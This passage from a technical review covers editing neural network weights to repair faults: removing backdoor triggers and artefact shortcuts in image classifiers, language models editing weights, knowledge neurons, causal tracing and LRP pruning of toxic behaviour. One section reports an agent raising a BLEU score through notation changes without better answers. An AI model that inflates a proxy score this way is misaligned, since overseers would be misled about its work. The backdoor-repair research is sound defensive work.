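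Attribution contributed less. Selecting layers by attribution roughly halved the attack success rate that remained after the fixed edit. On ImageNet, it also reduced accuracy more, to 66.77% compared with 67.87% for the fixed layer. With 20 cleaned pictures, the edit of selected layers did better on both measures, but the table doesn't include a fixed edit with 20 pictures for comparison.

The supplement to *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* repeats the test with a different logo, and selecting the layers mattered more in this test. With one cleaned picture, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 4.49% for the fixed layer and 0.65% for selected layers. On ImageNet, the rates were 15.24% and 6.15%, and the selected layers also kept slightly more accuracy.

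To test the selector directly, the researchers edited each layer separately and checked whether the attribution score had identified the best one. It had for four of five ResNet-18 networks (80%), four of five ResNet-34 networks (80%) and one of two EfficientNet-B4 networks (50%). Random choice would have succeeded about 13%, 6% and 8% of the time, because the networks had 8, 16 and 12 candidate layers, respectively. The test covered only these 12 networks.

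A repair should also work on triggers that look different from the example. Yang and colleagues trained another network with triggers in five positions and edited it using one corrupted picture with the trigger at the bottom right. Attack success there fell from 99.7% to 6.4%, and at three other positions it fell from above 99% to about 9%. Overall accuracy dropped by 0.4 percentage points. This is strong generalisation from a single example, and the convolutional layer probably helped because it uses the same weights at every position.

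The method needs more data than the single cleaned picture. The program estimates C from many other activations and needs labelled pictures to measure overall accuracy. The method also requires knowing that the picture contains a misleading feature and what the picture would look like without it. The guarantee that Yang and colleagues derive for their edit applies to a network trained on both corrupted and clean inputs, which has therefore already learned the correct response.

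### Removing artefacts without losing useful features

Yang and colleagues also corrected reliance on artefacts, such as a logo or coloured sticker that often appears with one class. They induced this reliance by adding logos to about half the training pictures of one class. They tested each network on that class with and without the logo. The difference in accuracy shows how much the network relies on the artefact.

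They compared their edits with two methods, P-ClArC and A-ClArC, which add a module that acts on the artefact's signal inside the network. Both methods also aim to correct a learned strategy, but they don't change a chosen neuron's upstream weights. Samek, Müller and Lapuschkin, three of the patent's inventors, helped develop both.

| Method, CIFAR-10 | Cleaned pictures | Accuracy on all classes | Affected class, without logo | Affected class, with logo |
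|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited network | none | 94.00% | 94.42% | 100.00% |
| Fine-tuning | 20 | 93.47% | 88.97% | 99.62% |
| P-ClArC | 20 | 88.29% | 16.89% | 17.12% |
| A-ClArC | 20 | 92.41% | 76.77% | 79.34% |
| Edit of the final layer | 1 | 93.19% | 96.65% | 98.88% |
| Edit of selected layers | 1 | 92.93% | 94.29% | 96.15% |
| Edit of selected layers | 20 | 93.99% | 94.30% | 94.42% |

P-ClArC nearly closed the gap, but only because the network could no longer recognise the class in either form, so the gap alone is a poor measure of success. Overall accuracy can also hide such damage. On ImageNet, P-ClArC reduced accuracy on the affected class without the logo from 81% to 8%, but with 1,000 classes, this loss lowers overall accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

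One possible cause is that the artefact shares a direction with useful features. Suppose a layer represents an artefact by the direction (1, 0), and the class score is the dot product of the layer's activations with (0.6, 0.8). A picture without the artefact, with activations (0.6, 0.8), scores 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Removing the first component from every picture's activations lowers this picture's score to 0.64.

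*From Hope to Safety* addresses artefacts by fine-tuning the weights with a penalty on the output's gradient along the artefact's direction. Like the page-61 procedure, it changes weights by gradient steps, but it targets a direction in a layer's activations instead of a neuron. In the example above, a strong penalty would push the first weight of the class score from 0.6 towards zero and cause the same loss on the clean picture. *Reactive Model Correction* (2024) addresses this harm to useful features by suppressing the artefact's direction only under certain conditions. These conditions must be checked whenever the network runs, so the method is closer to run-time steering than to a lasting weight edit.

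The medical test used photographs of skin lesions from the ISIC collection. Some pictures of benign lesions contained coloured patches, and the classifier had learned to treat patches as evidence of a benign lesion. Yang and colleagues made ten cleaned examples by covering the patches with skin from elsewhere in the picture. Editing selected layers reduced the gap between patched and unpatched pictures from 26 percentage points to 1.5. Editing the fixed layer reduced it to 4.5, and A-ClArC with twenty cleaned pictures reduced it to 5. Overall accuracy rose from 79% to 80%.

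Almost all of the reduction came from lower accuracy on patched pictures, which fell from 87.5% to 62.5%. Accuracy on unpatched pictures barely changed, from 61.5% to 61%. The edit removed a misleading reason for correct answers but didn't make the classifier better at recognising benign lesions, so a clinic would still need a better one.

The supplement to *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* reports a clearer improvement on Waterbirds, a dataset where the background often indicates whether a bird is a land or water species. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background rose from 62.9% to 66.8% with the fixed layer and to 69.2% with selected layers, which left overall accuracy unchanged at 87.7%.

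### Edits chosen by language models

In weight-space programming, a general-purpose language model directly reads and writes a network's weights to match a description in ordinary language, without an optimiser or gradient descent. Takehi and colleagues, who defined the method, report in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) that they used it to fix a failing control network by changing 3.5% of its weights.

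In *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, Ropinski and Kranz (2026) had language models edit the weights of image classifiers. Like the page-61 procedure, their method selects features and makes lasting weight changes, but it uses no relevance map and forbids gradients. The language models could inspect activations and weights, make up to eight edits, and test the results with up to 20 forward probes. They never saw the pictures. For each request, they had five or eight examples of what to change and 64 of what to preserve.

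The requests included moving a bird species to another class, correcting a confusion between two classes, and correcting misclassified sketches. Ropinski and Kranz scored each edit by its success on new pictures minus the share of other pictures it disturbed, so a perfect edit would score 1. On ordinary networks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.63 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.60.

Almost all the edits changed the final layer. Opus, a language model working without gradients, typically used a rank-one change that raised the new class's weights and lowered the old class's weights for a few features. It chose features that were more active on the examples to change than on those to preserve. In eight of nine settings, the edits had a cosine similarity between 0.51 and 0.87 with a gradient step computed from the same examples, but they were concentrated on fewer weights.

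In a few cases, the models edited earlier parts of the network. Nearly all of these edits changed a bias just before the last ReLU of a ResNet-18, most often to lower the activation of selected channels. Changing a bias is similar to editing an activation, but it shifts a channel's sum by the same amount on every input. Opus used these edits mainly on ordinary networks trained to classify birds, where edits had been hard to make.

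As a side effect, the first edit usually reduced accuracy on the full test set by about 10 percentage points for Opus and 5 to 10 for Astra. Later edits recovered part of this loss, but final accuracy was still 3 to 4 points below the unedited network's. This happened even though the models had 64 examples to preserve and could undo their changes, so testing a targeted edit on a small sample was not enough to protect the rest of the classifier.

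Ropinski and Kranz also trained networks to be easier to edit, by simulating edits during training and penalising failures and side effects. This raised the average scores to 0.74 for Astra and 0.72 for Opus. An earlier method that simulates one or a few gradient steps reached 0.71 and 0.68, which was not significantly worse. The largest gains came where ordinary networks were hardest to edit. On one bird task, Opus needed a weight change about five times as large in an ordinary network as in one trained for editing. Someone planning activation edits could in principle prepare a network in the same way, but the final accuracy loss of 3 to 4 points occurred with every training method.

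A successful edit doesn't show that the language model understood the weights, because the model may have found the edit by search, as *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* notes. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) describes a later optimisation method that works without a language model. This method used fewer forward passes than the agent of Takehi and colleagues and produced a better repair of a language model.

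### One fault repaired in three ways

In *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and Petersen (2026) repaired the same fault by fine-tuning, removing selected directions from weight matrices, and weight-space programming. Like the page-61 procedure, the direction-removal method selects parts of the network by how they respond to one part of the input, but it doesn't take a gradient step on a neuron's activation. Fine-tuning does take gradient steps, but it doesn't target a chosen neuron.

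Their model, OmniLearned, classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in high-energy collisions. At a threshold that accepts 80% of jets from W bosons, adding one photon with 0.1% of a jet's momentum reduced this share to 54%, though such a weak particle should hardly matter. The model had probably learned a shortcut from two training datasets with different minimum energies for recorded particles, so that a very weak neutral particle made it treat the jet as part of the other dataset.

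To locate the fault, the researchers replaced each attention head's output with its output for the original jet. Replacing one head's output removed 58% of the photon's effect, and two more heads accounted for 19% and 17%. The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders, networks that express a layer's activations as combinations of a few active features from a large set. They used these to find one direction per head that responded to the weak particles, and removed it from the head's weights.

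They also looked for individual neurons that could serve the same purpose. Some carried up to 12% of the effect, but any that responded to most of the weak particles also responded to ordinary ones. Raising or lowering a single neuron's output, as the page-61 procedure does, would therefore probably have left most of the fault in place or disturbed ordinary jets.

The next table gives the remaining effect relative to the original model. "Response to physical changes" is how much of the model's normal sensitivity to real differences between jets remains, so 1 is ideal.

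| Method | Remaining effect of weak particles | W jets accepted with added photon | Response to physical changes | Changed parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 54% | 1 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.06 | 79% | 0.90 | 63,240 |
| Removing three directions | 0.11 | 78% | 0.78 | 1,533 |
| Language model | 0.05 | 79% | 1.01 | 10,122 |

All three methods nearly restored the acceptance rate and hardly changed accuracy on unmodified jets. They also reduced the model's normal sensitivity, which accuracy alone would not have shown. This loss was largest for the edit that changed the fewest parameters, so although a small edit is easier to inspect, its side effects aren't necessarily small. Deleting very weak neutral particles before they reached the model reduced the effect to 0.01 without any change to the weights.

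The language-model result varied between runs and depended on the information the model was given. Its figures in the table are medians of three runs in which Claude Opus 5.5 could request the correct predictions. The remaining error, measured as the distance from those predictions relative to the original model, ranged from 0.08 to 0.23. The edits changed between 142 and 10,267 parameters. When Claude had only a description of the fault, the median error rose from 0.12 to 0.33. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues conclude that a single run is not enough to trust the method. The main comparison gives no ranges for the other two methods, so it doesn't show whether they are more consistent.

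The researchers then trained a new output layer to predict jet mass from each repaired model's internal activations. The weak photon changed this prediction by 10.6 GeV in the original model, 5.0 GeV after fine-tuning, and 1.1 GeV after either of the other repairs. Fine-tuning had corrected the classifier's output but left part of the fault in the activations that other outputs use.

Most of the language model's edits added a small detector for weak neutral particles in an earlier layer and hid those particles from the later attention heads. None acted mainly on the attention head that carried 58% of the measured effect. That head was a useful clue to the fault, but the best repairs changed other weights.

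## Experiments on language models

The published work most similar to the page-61 edit is on facts in language models. A single fact, such as the capital of Ireland, is a clear target for an engineer.

### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Dai, Dong and colleagues looked for the neurons behind single facts in BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. Like the page-61 procedure, their method chooses individual neurons for one purpose, but it has no relevance region and uses integrated gradients instead of LRP. It changes the neurons' activations at run time, or their outgoing weights by a formula, and does not change the upstream weights.

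The search starts from a sentence with a gap, such as "The capital of Ireland is __". For a neuron with activation a, the program scales the activation from zero up to a in 20 steps and adds up the gradients:

score = a · ∫ P′(ta) dt, with t from 0 to 1,

where P is the probability of the correct answer as a function of this one activation. Because nothing else changes along the path, the integral equals P(a) − P(0), the amount of probability the model would lose if the neuron were zero.

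The program keeps the neurons that score at least 20% of the highest score for that sentence. It repeats the search with other wordings of the same fact and keeps only neurons that appear in most of them, to exclude those that respond to grammar or to a particular word. Dai and colleagues adjusted the required share of wordings to leave an average of two to five neurons per fact. Across 27,738 facts, the search found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact among BERT's 36,864 feed-forward neurons, mostly in the top layers.

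To test the neurons, Dai and colleagues set their activations to zero or doubled them, and did the same with neurons chosen by activation size:

| Measure | Chosen by attribution | Chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in probability of the correct answer, neurons set to zero | −29.0% | −1.5% |
| Change in probability of the correct answer, neurons doubled | +31.2% | −1.3% |
| Neurons shared by two facts of the same kind | 1.23 | 2.85 |
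| Neurons shared by two facts of different kinds | 0.09 | 1.92 |

The first row partly reflects the selection criterion, because the search picks neurons whose removal lowers the probability. The second row is better evidence for an activation edit, because raising a neuron's activation above normal helped on average, which the search does not guarantee. The changes are relative, so a probability of 0.50 would rise to about 0.66, but one of 0.05 would rise only to about 0.07, which may not change the model's answer.

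### Editing the neurons' outgoing weights

Dai and colleagues also edited weights permanently to replace one answer with another. They first excluded neurons that many facts of the same kind shared. They then subtracted the old answer's word vector from the outgoing weights of about four remaining neurons and added eight times the new answer's vector. On ten facts for each of 34 relations, the model's answer changed in 48.5% of cases and became the intended one in 34.4%. The same edit to random neurons changed 4.7% of answers and never produced the intended one.

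The comparison with random neurons shows that the selection mattered, but it doesn't show that the selected neurons had stored the old fact. The formula writes the new word directly into the outgoing weights, so it works through any neuron that is active on the sentence. The random neurons may have failed because most were inactive on the sentence. A stricter control would have used other neurons that were equally active on it.

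In another test, Dai and colleagues tried to erase whole relations by setting the outgoing weights of 20 neurons to zero. The table shows how perplexity changed on sentences about the erased relation and on all others.

| Erased relation | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Change on other relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 | 2,996 | +1.1% |
| Citizenship | 28.0 | 38.3 | +4.2% |
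| Occupation | 2,279 | 5,202 | +4.3% |
| Work location | 58 | 140 | +10.1% |

The side effects were small, but part of the intended effect was also limited because the model could hardly predict people's birthplaces before the edit. Its perplexity of 1,450 corresponds to an average probability of about 1 in 1,450 for the right word. The edit weakened citizenship least, which was the relation the model predicted best. Dai and colleagues presented both tests as a proof of concept and left precise editing to future work.

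### Facts or word patterns

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same search to grammar instead of facts, again without a relevance region or a gradient step on weights. It used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses". The search traced the choice between singular and plural to two neurons in BERT, one for "this" and "that" and one for "these" and "those". Setting them to zero shifted the probabilities of other words that mark number.

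Niu and colleagues concluded that feed-forward weights store "token expression patterns", or regularities in which words follow which, rather than knowledge. They reported that changing knowledge neurons mostly shifts probabilities and seldom changes the model's answer. The patterns the search finds also depend on superficial cues, such as how often two words occur together.

They proposed two further tests for edits of facts, and ROME failed both. The first, symmetry, requires a model edited to name Rome as the capital of Canada to also answer "Canada" when asked which country has Rome as its capital. The second, synonymy, requires a model that has learned that a dentist treats toothache to also accept that a dentist treats tooth pain.

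Symmetry is a demanding test because a model can learn a sentence in one direction without learning its reverse. A fair benchmark for an edited fact would be how often the same model can reverse facts it learned in ordinary training. Failure on synonyms is harder to dismiss, because an edit that works for "toothache" but not for "tooth pain" has failed to generalise to an input with the same meaning, whatever we call the contents of the weights.

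This distinction also matters for an activation edit. An engineer who lowers a neuron's response to water in a boat classifier needs the change to apply to lakes, rivers and harbours, not just to pictures with the same shade of blue. A neuron that passes a test on one wording or one photograph may be responding to another cue that happens to appear with the concept in that example.

### Whether the place that carries a fact is the best place to edit

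The page-61 procedure assumes that an edit should first find the responsible part and then change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this assumption directly on facts in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. The study compares layers instead of neurons and has no relevance region, but some of its edits take gradient steps on a selected layer's weights.

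For each of 652 facts that the model knew, they measured two things at the same layers. The first came from causal tracing, a way of locating a fact by intervention:

1. Run the model on a sentence about the subject and store the internal vectors.
2. Add random noise to the subject's words, which usually destroys the answer. In one example, the probability of "Seattle" as the location of the Space Needle fell from 0.923 to 0.001.
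3. Put the stored feed-forward outputs of a few neighbouring layers back into the noisy run, and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

The second measurement was how well an edit at that layer worked. Hase and colleagues used ROME to insert a false answer and recorded the rise in its probability as a fraction of the largest possible rise. If the assumption held, edits should work best at the layers where tracing had found the fact.

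The tracing results did not predict editing success. At layer 6, the usual layer for ROME in this model, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. In a regression, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

ROME leaves little variation to explain, because it scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last. Much of the 94.7% of variance explained by the choice of layer therefore probably reflects the difference between the last layer and the others. Hase and colleagues also tested harder cases, covering five goals and four editing methods: ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of one layer or of five neighbouring layers with a limit on how far any weight could move. In these cases, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance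 on average. This left much more for tracing to predict, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

Two of the goals closely resemble the page-61 edit. "Fact amplification" raises the probability of the answer the model already gives, and "fact erasure" lowers it. Amplification by fine-tuning one layer is nearly the page-61 procedure, with the output as the chosen neuron. Tracing was of almost no use for either goal, even though knowing where a fact is stored should help most with strengthening or erasing it.

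Tracing helped most when the edit had to produce the correct answer from the noisy sentence, the same situation that tracing measures. Even then it added only about 3 points, and editing an early or middle layer regardless of the tracing result worked better. The main finding also held for a second model (GPT2-XL), a second dataset, and a method that locates facts by setting internal vectors to zero.

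### Why contribution and ease of editing can differ

Hase and colleagues suggest that one layer can override what others contribute, because all layers add to the same residual stream. For example, an edit at layer 6 can outweigh information that enters at layer 16. Many layers could hold a given fact, and training happens to put it in some of them.

The small network used throughout gives a simple version of this. On the target input (2, 1), n1 has a relevance of 2 for the output and n2 a relevance of 1. Suppose an engineer wants to raise y by 0.5 by changing only one neuron's incoming weights. Both neurons receive the values (1, 2) and feed the output with a weight of 1, so the smallest sufficient change is (0.1, 0.2) for either of them. Although n1 contributes twice as much as n2, it is no easier to edit. The two edits can have different side effects, however. On the other input used earlier,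 (1, 2), h1 is off and h2 is 3.25, so either edit raises y by 0.65. On (2, 0), where n2 is off, the edit to n1 raises y by 0.3, while the edit to n2 has no effect.

Localisation might therefore be better used to find places where an edit does little harm. Hase and colleagues measured whether edits disturbed facts about similar subjects, and found that tracing did not predict this either. But tracing measures only how much information a layer carries about the fact being edited, not the layer's role in other facts.

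The result covers only short English sentences about facts and two models that are small by current standards. Tracing also helped with other choices, such as the decision to edit at the last word of the subject. Most importantly, the study compared whole layers, so it does not show whether attribution is a good way to choose neurons within a layer.

The results described earlier are mixed. In the refusal test of Eswar and colleagues, it mattered which rows LRP selected within layers. The layer score of Yang and colleagues, which accounts for the direction of the edit, usually identified the best layer. But in the particle-physics model, the language model's best repairs acted mainly outside the attention head that carried most of the fault.

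Circuits are the small subnetworks behind a particular behaviour. According to *RESCUE* (2026), the methods for finding them that scale to large models look for the parts that preserve a behaviour, which need not be the parts that cause an error. *RESCUE* instead uses feedback from several generated answers to learn a mask over the model's components that locates errors for repair. The same distinction applies to weight edits guided by relevance maps, because layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starting from a wrong answer finds what contributed to it but misses inactive neurons that should have responded.

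### Removing neurons with LRP

Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, used LRP to find and delete the neurons behind toxic text. Samek and Lapuschkin, two of the patent's inventors, worked on the study. Both the study and the page-61 procedure use LRP and select neurons, but the study uses no relevance region, averages over many inputs, and removes neurons or single weights without any gradient step.

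To choose which neurons to remove, the program subtracts each neuron's average relevance on texts that trigger the unwanted behaviour from its average relevance on general text. It removes the neurons with the lowest scores. For example, a neuron with relevances of 0.1 on general text and 0.9 on toxic text scores −0.8, and one with 0.9 and 1.2 scores −0.3. The program removes the first neuron before the second, although the second contributes more to the toxic text, because the second also contributes much more to general text. The page-61 passage has no such comparison. An engineer could add one by computing relevance on a few protected inputs as well as on the target input.

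Hatefi and colleagues used 93 prompts to which OPT, a family of language models, had given highly toxic replies, along with 128 general texts. They removed 100 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, from the first weight matrices of the feed-forward blocks. Average toxicity fell significantly, and in the best case perplexity on Wikipedia text did not rise. A second test used 53 prompts that made the model repeat itself. Removing about 7,000 individual weights, or 0.03%, reduced the repetition with little loss of fluency. Plain gradients and Wanda gave only partial improvements.

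The effect varied between prompts. The prompt-by-prompt results come from the same 93 prompts used to choose the neurons, so they show success on the target inputs but not whether the effect generalises to new prompts. Perplexity is also a narrow test of side effects, and it would not have detected the loss of mathematical ability in the refusal experiment by Eswar and colleagues.

Removing too few components hardly changed the behaviour, and removing many damaged the model. The outcome also depended strongly on which type of layer the program edited. Hatefi and colleagues add that the two sets of texts have to isolate the behaviour. If all the toxic prompts were about politics, the comparison would also pick out neurons that respond to politics.

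In their compression test, they removed half of the weights in every row of Llama-3-8B's weight matrices, choosing them by LRP or by Wanda. Perplexity rose from 6.1 to 9.8 with LRP and to 9.9 with Wanda, while average accuracy on standard tasks fell from 63.9% to 55.2% with LRP and to 57.1% with Wanda. LRP had no clear advantage here, unlike in the audit by Eswar and colleagues. This may be because every row had to lose the same share of its weights, whereas in the audit LRP could favour some layers over others.

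In a third test, Hatefi and colleagues tried to reduce a small OPT model to the components it needs to work out who receives something in a sentence with two names. Each method ranked components in the way that suited it best. LRP, which ranked weights across the whole model, preserved the ability with the fewest weights. This supports using LRP to find what matters for a specific behaviour, as an activation edit requires, more than using it to find what the model can work without.

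### Stricter tests and repeated edits

Reported success in editing depends heavily on how success is defined. Dai and colleagues required the new answer to become the model's most probable one. In the CounterFact results given earlier for AlphaEdit, an edit succeeded if the new answer was more probable than the old one, even if a third word was more probable than both. Tests of generalisation have often been lenient too. Niu and colleagues point out that many only switch between fixed templates, such as "The capital of Canada is" and "Canada's capital is".

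Yao and colleagues (2023) tested whether edited models also answer correctly about the consequences of an edit. If an edit changes someone's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should also say that the person studied in Boston rather than Dublin. Editing methods scored about 90% on rephrased questions and about 50% on such consequences. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) likewise attributes much of the reported success of editing methods to lenient evaluation.

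A slightly shifted copy of the target image would be the equivalent of a template test for an activation edit. A photograph of another boat in different weather is a harder test and better shows whether the edit is useful.

Repeated editing causes a separate problem. In experiments by Hase and colleagues, a single ROME edit in GPT-J raised the probability of the new answer to nearly 1. In the CounterFact tests described earlier, however, ROME did poorly after 2,000 edits and AlphaEdit after 5,000.

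Neuron-level Sequential Editing (2024), *Editing Memories Through Few Targeted Neurons* (2025) and NMKE (2025) try to limit the damage by restricting each edit's weight updates to selected neurons. The limits of sparse masks apply here too, and if many edits select the same few neurons, their effects will still accumulate in those neurons.

### Random edits of equal size

In *Scalpel and Brush*, Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026) let a language-model agent edit the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small model trained for mathematics, and compared the edits with random ones of the same size. The edits are lasting changes to selected weights, some of them found by gradient descent, but the study does not use relevance maps or target a single chosen neuron.

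The agent's main task was to improve the model's solutions to differential equations, as measured by BLEU. This score, from 0 to 1, measures how many short sequences of symbols in an answer also occur in a reference answer. The agent could change at most 131,072 weights and test its edits up to 50 times on 150 problems. It made three independent attempts. The table gives the results on those problems for second-order equations and for equations with a polynomial on the right-hand side. "Correct" is the share of solutions that a program confirmed by substituting them into the equation.

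| Edit | Weights changed | BLEU, second-order | BLEU, polynomial | Correct, second-order | Correct, polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.461 | 0.363 | 88% | 92% |
| First run: 64 neurons, layers 15 and 19 | 98,304 | 0.590 | 0.589 | 80% | 92% |
| Second run: vectors of two symbols | 3,072 | 0.571 | 0.886 | 84% | 100% |
| Third run: 85 neurons, layer 27 | 130,335 | 0.551 | 0.884 | 84% | 96% |
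| Random neurons, layers 15 and 19 | 98,304 | 0.463–0.468 | 0.361–0.364 | 82–86% | 92% |
| Neurons of the first run, random direction | 98,304 | 0.457 | 0.359 | 90% | 88% |

Random changes of the same size in the same layers had almost no effect on BLEU, and changing the agent's chosen neurons in a random direction had just as little. The direction of the change was therefore essential. The controls don't show that the choice of neurons was essential too, because nobody fitted a direction for randomly chosen neurons. The agent succeeded in three quite different places, which suggests that many locations would have worked, much as Hase and colleagues found for facts.

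Pruning tests in the same study also suggest that a single successful edit is weak evidence that its location was special. Two runs removed 15% and 12.5% of the feed-forward neurons, one mainly from the last layers and the other mainly from the first layers. The two sets had only 86 neurons in common, yet both pruned models kept their BLEU scores on new problems.

### Better form without better answers

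The rise in BLEU came from a change in notation rather than better mathematics. The reference answers put braces around every subscript and exponent, which the unedited model usually did not do, and all three edits made it write them. In the first run, the probability of an opening brace after the exponent sign rose from 0.49 to 0.9997. The gain in BLEU persisted on new problems, but the share of correct second-order solutions in one test set was 76–83%, compared with 81% for the unedited model. Prompting the model to use the reference notation did not have the same effect.

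The agent had followed its instructions. Only the separate substitution check showed that its 20 to 28% higher score on second-order equations came from different typography. The gap between score and correctness was even wider in a repair made after an entire layer was removed. After one run trained some of the remaining weights on reference answers, BLEU for polynomial equations was 0.46 higher than the original model's, but the share of correct second-order solutions had fallen from 70% to zero.

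A chosen neuron's activation is the same kind of proxy, so anyone editing the weights needs a measure of prediction accuracy that was not used to compute the edit.

Koltcov and colleagues also varied the strength of the first edit. At half strength, BLEU for second-order equations rose only from 0.461 to 0.500. It reached 0.594 at three quarters strength and 0.542 at one and a half times the original strength, but at that highest strength only 40% of the solutions were correct, down from 88%. The model writes its most probable symbol at each step, so its output changes little until one symbol overtakes another, and then many answers change at once. The edit to a classifier on page 61 would have a similar threshold, because the predicted class stays the same until its score falls below another. The engineer should therefore try several step sizes and check the side effects at each.

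A second task, sorting short online comments into seven emotions, shows that a weight edit can also bring a real improvement. Before the edit, the model named one of the seven emotions in only 39% of its test answers, and its accuracy was 8%, below the 14% expected from guessing. The three edits raised accuracy to between 39% and 45%. A control edit that only forced the model to name some emotion reached 17%, as did one with random directions.

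In two of the runs, the agent trained a simple linear classifier on the model's internal vector and wrote it into the output weights of the seven labels. The model's activations already carried information about the emotion, and the edit connected this information to the answer. Koltcov and colleagues got similar results with a standard regression at the location the agent had found, without any language model. This method used labelled examples of each emotion, which a page-61 edit does not have.

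Some of the agent's other edits failed on new data. Of its eight final edits for the differential equations, including those that removed neurons or layers, three exceeded the limit on lost BLEU on one set of new problems and two did on another. All of the edits that failed had met the limit on the original 150 problems by less than a single answer's effect on the score. The agent had selected them for their scores on those problems, so those scores were partly luck. An engineer who tries many neurons and step sizes on a few test images and keeps the best combination runs the same risk.
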